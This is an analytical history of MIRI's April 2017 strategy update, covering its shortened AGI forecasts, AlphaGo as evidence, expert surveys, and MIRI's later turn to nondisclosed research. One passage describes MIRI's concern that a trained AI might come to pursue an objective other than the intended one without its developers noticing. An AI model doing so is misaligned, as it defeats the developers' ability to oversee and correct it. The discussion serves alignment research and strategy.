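# MIRI's April 2017 Strategy Update and Its Shortened AGI Timelines

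## MIRI and forecasts of AGI around 2017

On 30 April 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, told its supporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come sooner than it had believed a year or two earlier. In the post, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's research staff gave "moderately higher probability" than before to AGI arriving before 2035, but still put medium-to-high probability on it not arriving by then. The post remains a point of reference because it attached a date to the forecast and MIRI changed its research and outreach in response to that forecast.

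Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, although MIRI used the term in 2017 without defining it. A person's timelines are their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. They are clearest when stated as the probability that AGI will arrive by each date, such as 10 percent by 2025 and 50 percent by 2060. The date with a 50 percent probability is the median. In its 2017 post, MIRI reported a change in a probability but gave no median. The two are easy to confuse, but someone whose median is 2060 can still think there is a one in four chance of AGI by 2035. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

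### The institute in early 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first it meant to build advanced AI itself. It declared on its US tax form that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky then decided he had been wrong to assume that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and by MIRI's own account the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in clear reasoning and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. From 2013 it concentrated on technical research.

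MIRI was small, with three researchers in June 2015 and about six by May 2016, since three people then made up half the team. Its budget was $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. It raised $2.29 million in 2016, more than it spent, but MIRI reported that the year's main fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the target, and that later gifts closed the gap. MIRI also received a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, during the year before October 2016.

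Nate Soares had run MIRI since 1 June 2015, when his predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, left for the charity evaluator GiveWell, as Muehlhauser wrote in the *June 2015 Newsletter*. Soares set the institute's strategy. Rob Bensinger, who managed research communications, wrote the April 2017 post based on Soares's ideas. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, had taken over staff management and other administration so that Soares could spend more time on research. Yudkowsky divided his time between research and writing about alignment theory.

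MIRI had two research agendas. One, agent foundations, was a mathematical programme that Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It was about how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, model a world that it is part of, weigh logical claims it has not had time to prove, and reason about successors smarter than itself. Soares explained why it was needed by saying that, even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible.

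The researcher Jessica Taylor led the machine-learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", from 2016. It was based on the assumption that AGI would resemble the learning systems of the time. Its eight problems included how to make a system notice when its training data leave a case ambiguous, how to help a human overseer judge its actions, and how to keep it from causing large side effects.

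The choice between these agendas depended partly on when advanced AI was expected to arrive. *New paper* (MIRI, 2016), the July announcement of the machine-learning agenda, said the new work would help most if advanced AI was relatively near and descended fairly directly from current techniques, whereas agent foundations was more agnostic about when and how it would come. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) put this more bluntly on an August workshop slide, which listed "AGI might be developed soon" among its assumptions. MIRI planned to give each agenda about half its research time, so by July 2016, nine months before the 2017 post, it had already committed about half its research time to work suited to an early arrival. It did so as a hedge and did not claim that an early arrival was likely.

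### What MIRI had said about timelines before

The fullest earlier treatment is MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which Muehlhauser wrote while he was executive director. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes his argument. Muehlhauser put little weight on expert surveys because he suspected that they over-sampled optimists and because experts are bad at predicting AI. He also thought that extrapolating hardware trends would not settle the matter, since software looked like the bottleneck and its progress is uneven and hard to measure. Several plausible events, such as the end of steady growth in chip density or a collapse of society, could also change the pace. He concluded that one should not be confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away.

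Counted from 2013, those limits are 2043 and 2113. They rule out confidence that AGI would arrive by 2035, but otherwise leave the probability of its arrival by then almost entirely open. The 2017 statement, with its medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035, is consistent with Muehlhauser's advice, but an unchanged view would have been equally consistent.

In June 2015, in his second week as director, Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked for his AGI timeline, he answered "Eventually", then gave a 90 percent confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", assuming no global catastrophe came first. He added that this amounted to not knowing. The interval runs from 2020 to 2095. If he meant to leave a 5 percent chance on each side of it, his probability of AGI by 2035 could have been anything between 5 and 95 percent.

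In other answers from the same session, he gave a better idea of what he thought the date depended on. He listed the number of major insights still missing first among his strategic uncertainties. MIRI lowered its estimate of that number in April 2017 after the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. He also expected a fast takeoff, in which an AI that is better than humans at designing AI rapidly improves itself. On that view, most alignment work has to be finished before AGI arrives, so a ten-year change in the expected date matters a good deal.

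Another reader asked whether MIRI's own theory might help somebody build a dangerous system. Soares granted that a good formal account of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably shorten AGI timelines, but said he would still rather have ten years and practical systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems built from accumulated hacks.

MIRI's 2016 documents are vaguer about dates. When MIRI (2016) introduced its machine-learning programme in May, it described its general research agenda as "agnostic" about when AI would match human reasoning. It said it was adding the programme because recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be "very powerful and general". The August strategy update (MIRI, 2016) ranked technical progress first, hiring second and ties with other researchers third. It gave no date or probability for AGI, though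 Soares said in it that he would be writing about forecasting questions.

None of these statements contains a probability of AGI by 2035, so readers had no earlier figure for comparison when MIRI announced in April 2017 that its estimate had risen. The post did not include one either.

### What other forecasters expected

Before 2017, the usual reference for AGI timelines was a set of surveys that Bostrom reported in *Superintelligence*. Their combined median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The 50 percent date ranged from 2040 to 2050 across the four groups surveyed. A collection of public predictions that MIRI had commissioned also centred on about 2040.

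People who worked on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimated that selection in who enters the field could shift a group's median forecast by as much as a few decades, but allowed that people close to the work might understand it better. The same doubt applies to the forecasts of MIRI's staff, who had chosen their careers because they took AGI seriously.

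Machine-learning researchers in general expected AGI to take longer. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 percent) replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The paper came out in May 2017, just after MIRI's post, but the opinions in it were almost a year old. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1), but Grace and colleagues considered the difference small.

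Grace and colleagues mainly asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and at lower cost than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 percent after 9 years (about 2025) and 50 percent after 45 years (about 2061). A straight line between those two points gives roughly 21 percent at 2035. This is a rough estimate because the real curve is not straight, but it suggests that a typical machine-learning researcher in 2016 would not have found AGI by 2035 absurd.

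The definition pushes the date later because it requires a machine to do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI in the sense used here. The surveys in Bostrom's book required only that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which may explain part of the gap between 2040 and 2061.

The forecasts also varied widely with the question's wording, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single number. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents instead about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put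 its 50 percent date 122 years away, 77 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

The form of the question had a smaller effect. Some people named the year by which the probability would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent, and others gave the probability for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. In Grace and colleagues' regression, naming years brought the median about 30 percent nearer. The two forms are logically equivalent, and Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which gives better forecasts, so they averaged them.

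Respondents who took their first degree in Asia also gave a much earlier 50 percent date than those who took it in North America, 30 years away compared with 74. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's answer, though one would expect the most experienced researchers to differ from the rest if expertise were driving the forecasts.

The respondents also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and expected 20 of them within ten years. They thought AI would write a high-school history essay that would get high grades in just under 10 years, match the best entrants in the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition in about 34, and routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in about 43. Respondents educated in Europe expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 80 years, and those educated in North America expected it in 124. Grace and colleagues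 pointed out that the many forecasts for the coming decade would make it possible to test how reliable the experts were.

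## What the April 2017 post claimed and why

MIRI's archive lists the April post under Bensinger's name, and a footnote attributes the ideas to Soares. The forecast, however, was an average across MIRI's research staff.

### The 2035 statement

MIRI reported that its research staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had "a year or two ago". The researchers had no consensus on timelines, so MIRI combined their estimates to get both this increase and the medium-to-high probability of no AGI by then. MIRI wrote "by, e.g., 2035" because the year was only an example.

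MIRI did not say how it combined these estimates or how far apart they were. An average of so few estimates can also mislead. In a group of six, one person moving from 20 to 80 percent raises the average by ten points even if nobody else changes their estimate.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a moderate rise took the average probability of AGI before 2035 from 20 to 30 percent, still leaving 70 percent on no AGI by then. The odds would rise from 20:80, or 0.25, to 30:70, or about 0.43. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI comes before 2035 than if it does not. This rise would therefore take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Four independent and equally strong pieces of evidence would each need a ratio of only about 1.14.

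So the post's reasons could each be quite weak and still justify what it claimed. MIRI did not present the change as dramatic either. Its *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned "changes to our AI forecasts and research priorities" in a single line, along with new outreach goals and a collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### Funding, ambition and profit

MIRI listed four recent developments that pointed to shorter timelines and noted that the list was far from exhaustive. Three of them were about how much effort was going into AI, and the fourth, AlphaGo, was about how hard the remaining problems were.

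The first was that AI research had become more visibly exciting and better funded, which would probably draw more top talent from both the current workforce and the next generation. If a fixed number of discoveries stands between current AI and AGI, more researchers should make them sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the discoveries can be made in parallel, which MIRI did not discuss. The effect takes time, but a student who chose AI in 2017 would have well over a decade of experience by 2035.

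MIRI's second reason was that AGI was gaining scholarly attention and had become the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR, Facebook's AI research group. Better narrow systems do not necessarily add up to a general one, so the date of AGI depends partly on how many people are trying to build it. MIRI had seen the change in attitude first-hand. According to its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Soares had just sat on a technical safety panel with people from DeepMind and OpenAI at the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, and had an exchange there with FAIR's head, Yann LeCun. But having AGI as a goal is weak evidence of progress towards it. In January, Constantin (2017) quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage in *Performance Trends in AI*. Brundage thought that the field had mostly found general ways to build narrow systems, which need not bring general systems much closer.

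The third reason was that research groups associated with AGI were showing "much clearer external signs of profitability". The post gave no examples. Profit affects when AGI arrives mainly by making a collapse in funding less likely. AI had been through such collapses, called AI winters, and another would have pushed AGI well past 2035.

These three reasons overlap a good deal. Profits attract investment, investment pays for researchers, and ample funding lets those researchers aim at AGI. Multiplying three separate likelihood ratios would therefore count much of the same evidence more than once.

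### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search every line of play in either game, but in Go programmers had also failed to write programs that could judge who is ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explained how DeepMind overcame this with two kinds of neural network.

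The policy network suggests moves. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from other groups. The team then trained a copy of this network to win games instead of imitating people, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

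The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy network gives high probabilities and gradually shifts to moves it has tried less often. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value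 network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search visited most.

The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly, and won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed this was at least a decade away.

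Two stronger versions followed before MIRI's post. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gave the details of both versions in October 2017.

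### From Go to other tasks

MIRI did not think AlphaGo was a large conceptual advance. What it took from AlphaGo was that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to a task as hard for humans, and as dependent on pattern recognition, as professional Go. It therefore lowered its estimate of how many significant conceptual breakthroughs AI needed to rival humans in other domains. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

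1. Experts thought professional-level Go was at least ten years away.
2. Existing techniques and a lot of computing power achieved it without a major new concept.
3. So experts had overestimated how many new ideas a task like Go requires.
4. Many other tasks resemble Go in relying on pattern recognition that people find hard to put into words.
5. So those tasks probably need fewer new ideas too, and if ideas keep arriving at the same rate, AGI comes sooner.

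The last step can change the predicted date by many years. For example, with a significant breakthrough every six years, AGI arrives around 2047 if five are missing and around 2035 if only three are. Nobody knew how often breakthroughs would come or how many were missing, which is one reason the argument could support little more than a moderate change in probability.

Step 2 holds up fairly well. Tree search, neural networks for images and learning from self-play all existed before AlphaGo, and DeepMind's achievement was to combine them. Silver and colleagues called the combination novel, but they also noted that the networks learned through general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, relied on a handcrafted evaluation function. Researchers had learned from Deep Blue's win mainly that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo was better evidence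 about the methods because less of it was specific to the game.

Step 4 is much weaker. Go has fixed rules, so a computer that knows them has a perfect simulator. It can generate millions of games, look ahead without error and learn who won each game. AlphaGo depended on all of this in training and during play. A manager or a biologist has no such simulator and may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games with perfect information. Success at Go therefore lowers the estimate a lot for tasks with a simulator and a clear score, and less for everything else AGI would have to do.

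Constantin raised a different problem three months before MIRI's post, when she compared performance in several fields before and after deep learning. She found clear jumps in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012. She found none in strategy games or language tasks, and ambiguous evidence in machine translation and arcade games. AlphaGo was notably stronger than its predecessors, but it also used far more hardware and data. In the AlphaGo team's own figures, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo, the rating scale for players. She argued that "you get out what you put in", and that recent progress gave no reason to think existing algorithms were already general.

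Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In a passage reproduced on Issa Rice's wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Much of the disagreement is over what the trend should include. AlphaGo's strength was surprising when plotted against time, but less so after adjusting for hardware, data and team size.

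The speed of the advance also depends on the starting point. MIRI wrote that AI went from being unable to beat the worst professionals to dominating the best in "a few months". That fits the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, but the 60–0 result came fifteen months after the Fan Hui match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that programs had passed human beginners by about 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017. Computers therefore took about thirty years to cross the whole human range, though they crossed the professional part very quickly.

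If more hardware and data explain AlphaGo's strength, as Constantin concluded, then MIRI was right that Go did not need a conceptual breakthrough. But her finding undercuts the word "surprisingly", because anyone who had allowed for the extra resources should have been less surprised than the experts were, and should have changed their timelines less. It also suggests that further progress by the same route would be expensive.

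### AlphaGo Zero

Six months after the post, DeepMind produced a stronger test of the argument. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October as a step towards algorithms that reach superhuman performance with no human input. It started from random play and learned without any human games. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played quick games to the end.

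AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from its own search. In each position, the network output move probabilities p and a value v, and the tree search used them to produce better probabilities π. After the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learned to predict the winner and the moves its search would choose, which made later searches stronger.

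After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs to the older program's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also found that switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. On their scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins 75 percent of the time.

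Constantin had written that doing better than her hardware trend would also require new algorithms. AlphaGo Zero had new algorithms, and they were simpler than the old ones. This strengthens step 2, unless a program learning from its own search counts as a conceptual breakthrough. It adds little support for step 4, because DeepMind still gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games.

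In its November newsletter, MIRI (2017) summarised the result as superhuman play within three days using 4 TPUs, but the finished program used those chips to play. Training the network took 64 GPU workers, and the three-day run also included 4.9 million self-play games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasted around 200 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken about twelve years, so many machines must have shared the work.

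Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence in his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how fast advanced AI would improve. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had pulled far ahead using a simple design. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he thought gains this fast, without generality or self-improvement, were still a bad sign for anyone expecting AGI's capabilities to grow slowly.

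Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple tools that were superhuman at something, such as sorting lists, and that one more was little evidence either way. In his experience, broad systems needed complicated combinations of such tools. His reply also applies to MIRI's April argument, since it amounts to rejecting step 4. But the debate was mainly about how quickly AI would improve once it was near human level, so one can accept Yudkowsky's side and still expect AGI after 2035.

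### What followed for strategy

MIRI drew two conclusions from its new timelines. One was that relationships with the existing leaders in AI safety and capabilities now mattered more. If AGI comes soon, fewer important new organisations will have time to enter the field, so those already in it will have more influence over how AGI turns out. The argument is reasonable, but MIRI's first reason for shorter timelines weakens it, because people also start new laboratories when a field is full of money and talent.

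The other conclusion was about research. Shorter timelines favour work that can pay off sooner, and they make AGI more likely to share features with present-day machine learning, since there is less time for something else to replace it. The second effect may be small. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of resembling current systems if it comes before 2035 and a 40 percent chance if it comes later. Raising the probability of an early arrival from 20 to 30 percent then raises the overall chance only from 48 to 52 percent. AlphaGo could support a larger increase, because it was also direct evidence that current methods go further than expected.

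MIRI said it had "already been trending" in both directions for other reasons. Half the research team had moved to the machine-learning agenda in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year, set out practical research problems and also led MIRI to spend less time on broad outreach and more on researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. The new forecast made MIRI move faster and with more confidence, so it only partly explains what the institute did next.

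### "There's No Fire Alarm"

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) included an extract. In its end-of-year fundraiser, MIRI (2017) referred readers to both this essay and the April post for its new views. The essay gives no date for AGI and is about whether anyone should wait for clearer evidence before working on alignment.

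Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, and that every sign short of AGI itself would remain open to dispute.

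Yudkowsky's main evidence was that even the people closest to a technology often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also described questioning a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, and tentatively. He concluded that their long timelines did not come from any real model of progress.

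MIRI's own update did treat AlphaGo as a sign about timing, but Yudkowsky argued that evidence can shorten timelines without revealing how long they are. He thought AlphaGo showed that available techniques would go further towards generality than expected, but that nobody could know whether AGI reliably follows ten years after a computer becomes champion at Go. That view is compatible with moderately raising the probability of AGI by a given date, but it would count strongly against naming a year with confidence.

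The main objection came from Katja Grace, lead author of the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay but thought its picture of fire alarms was wrong, because people often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. She argued that societies usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it, so people have options between acting at once and waiting until it is too late.

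Grace's account of how people respond to risk is persuasive, and it leaves more room for governments and researchers to change course before AGI arrives. She did not dispute that the signs would be ambiguous, and she admitted that the gradual process she described did not look obviously adequate. Whether that process is fast enough depends on when AGI arrives, which neither essay could establish.

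## What MIRI did next, from 2017 to 2026

The April post also set out MIRI's plans for the rest of 2017, which were to begin exploratory research in private, do less public research, write up its strategic views for other groups, and hire researchers and software engineers. On 21 March, Soares had recorded how much progress he expected the public research to make by the end of the year, so that part of the plan is easy to check.

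### Predicted and actual progress

Soares rated progress in each category from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "limited", 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". The score depended on the largest technical result in the category, so ten modest results counted the same as one. He expected fewer new public results than in 2015 and 2016, partly because researchers would spend fewer hours on them.

In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant reorganised agent foundations into four categories. Decision theory kept its name. Embedded world-models, about how a reasoner can model a world larger than itself, replaced "logical uncertainty and naturalized induction". Robust delegation, about how to build a successor or helper that one can trust, replaced "Vingean reflection". Subsystem alignment, about keeping the parts of a system from working against each other, was new. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) translated the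 predictions into these terms and scored the results.

| Category in March 2017 | Category in the review | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Embedded world-models | 2 | 2 |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | No separate score | 1 | – |
| Value specification | No separate score | 1 | – |

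Two of the three comparable predictions were exactly right and the third was far too low. The renaming does not explain the miss. Robust delegation also included work on teaching AI systems human values, and a broader category is more likely to contain a large result, but Soares had predicted only 1 for the neighbouring categories too. MIRI's first example of progress also belonged to the old category. It was on the tiling problem, which is how an agent can justify trusting successors that reason as it does. Soares later wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem while working mainly on the new private research, so that research may account for some of the public progress he had not expected.

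The scores are a poor measure of MIRI's overall productivity, because MIRI graded itself and gave no score to its private work. Its records for earlier years are also inconsistent. In April it listed its 2016 predictions as 5 for logical uncertainty and 1 for Vingean reflection, but in the review it listed both as 3.

### Money, hiring and the missing write-ups

MIRI planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. It raised $5,849,500, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42 percent came in cryptocurrency during a price boom, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Even without cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million, including the first $1.25 million of a grant that Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* puts at $3.75 million.

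This money let MIRI grow faster than it could have on its 2016 income, and the forecast gave it a reason to hurry. In December 2017 MIRI aimed to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers, and by 2020 it was spending more than $7.4 million a year.

MIRI published the promised write-ups late or only in part. It had said they would cover guidelines for AGI projects, why alignment is difficult, why developers need to understand how an AI system's reasoning achieves its objectives, and AGI limited to particular tasks. With its December 2017 fundraiser, it published a condensed strategy instead. It argued that the most likely route to a good outcome was for a well-run project to build a limited, aligned AGI and use it to end the period of greatest danger. MIRI said it would explain later what such a project needed. When a reader asked about this explanation,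 a staff member answered that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing.

Yudkowsky's 2017 draft on the subject appeared in 2022, with little editing. By then he and Soares had stopped focusing on their own alignment research, and MIRI had become more eager to share its thinking.

MIRI's outreach plans changed too. In April 2017 it wanted to exchange views with OpenAI, DeepMind and other groups, since shorter timelines made the existing players more important, and it held such discussions that year. But in a November 2018 research update, MIRI (2018) wrote that it was no longer trying to influence the field and would work only on the core problems of alignment. It thought that most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing some kind of outreach, and that its own strength was research. Within nineteen months, MIRI had therefore mostly stopped acting on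 the first of the April post's two strategic conclusions.

### Away from machine learning

MIRI soon cut back its machine-learning agenda, even though the other conclusion, that AGI had become more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, seemed to favour it. In its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI announced that Taylor, who led the agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire had left. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had joined as full-time researchers, and MIRI said that its research priorities had changed somewhat because of these changes in staff. In its later review, MIRI said that the researchers on the machine-learning agenda had moved on to other projects on good terms, and that their departure was the largest reason it had spent less than planned. MIRI still considered the agenda's problems highly important but had found them "less obviously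 tractable" than its other work.

The research that MIRI began in 2017 went in a different direction. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks, including AlphaGo's. Gradient descent repeatedly applies the rule

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, L(w) measures its error on the training data, and ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Each step moves the numbers in the opposite direction by a small distance set by η. After many steps the network performs well, but nobody has written down how it does so.

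MIRI saw this as the central difficulty. It argued that even large improvements in the reliability of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". It compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. An AI system trained to score well on one objective might likewise end up pursuing another, and developers who could not follow its reasoning might not find out.

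MIRI therefore wanted an optimisation method as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. It also looked for parts of thinking that it could make transparent, and ran experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet tried in software. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They did not expect to match the speed or efficiency of existing systems. Soares called the work "blue sky" research and judged it by "deconfusion", his word for learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which ordinary students can now reason about although it confused the best mathematicians of 1700.

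The April forecast is compatible with this research, since expecting AGI to come from gradient descent is a reason to try to give developers something safer. But shorter timelines made the attempt less likely to succeed, because MIRI had to find a new method, show that it worked on a large scale and persuade developers to adopt it before somebody built AGI the existing way. Work on aligning neural networks, if it had been possible at all, would at least have avoided the need to persuade developers to switch methods.

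Shorter timelines probably influenced how MIRI worked more than what it worked on. Agent foundations needed mathematicians with an unusual way of thinking, who were hard to find, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research. MIRI could therefore speed up the new research by hiring, which mattered to people who thought haste was essential. The researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of this work about three years before the 2018 update, so the ideas predate the change in timelines.

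### Keeping research private

In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep its exploratory research private at least until late that year and then reconsider. One reason it gave was that the research might help people build more capable AI, which would bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. The other was that researchers could concentrate better if they did not have to weigh the risks of publishing each result.

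The temporary arrangement became a general policy. In its November 2018 update, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI still published some work, mainly on agent foundations.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why the danger of publishing was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with upper and lower bounds, which show how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a similar discovery would be safe. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI did not know which its own ideas would resemble, and it might take years to find out.

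He pointed out that the second possibility matters less if timelines are short. If deep learning is already close to AGI, a new theory from MIRI has little time to influence how capable AI systems become, so there is less reason to hide it. But MIRI's researchers still disagreed about timelines, and Soares would not commit to a course "that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short". This was consistent with the 2035 statement. If the probability of AGI by 2035 were 30 percent, for example, a policy of publishing everything because AGI was near would have a 70 percent chance of resting on a false assumption.

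Soares gave other reasons for secrecy. He reported that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good. He also listed drawbacks, including fewer collaborations, less outside criticism, and more difficulty attracting staff and donors. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and could now accept them partly because money was less scarce. The donations of 2017 therefore helped make the secrecy possible.

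One benefit he claimed was that researchers could share ideas inside MIRI first and worry about wider publication later. Taylor, who left before the formal policy, described much stricter rules in 2021, writing that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also said he felt misunderstood in places, but his examples were about other passages. The rules may have loosened between her departure and the 2018 update, which would reconcile the two accounts.

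### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019 Taylor published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". It opens with an unnamed AI organisation claiming that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, that many of the reasons for thinking so are secret, and that they must stay secret because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. Outsiders can't check such a forecast. Taylor also argued that people who make these forecasts have an incentive to give early dates, because a technology that seems close attracts more money and attention, and that critics of the excitement face pressure to keep quiet.

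Readers took the organisation to be MIRI, where Taylor had worked and which had recently adopted its nondisclosure policy. But the description does not fit the April 2017 post well. MIRI had put medium-to-high probability on no AGI by 2035 and had published four of its reasons. It was keeping research results secret, which is different from hiding the evidence for a forecast, though outsiders could not tell whether some of that research had also influenced its timelines.

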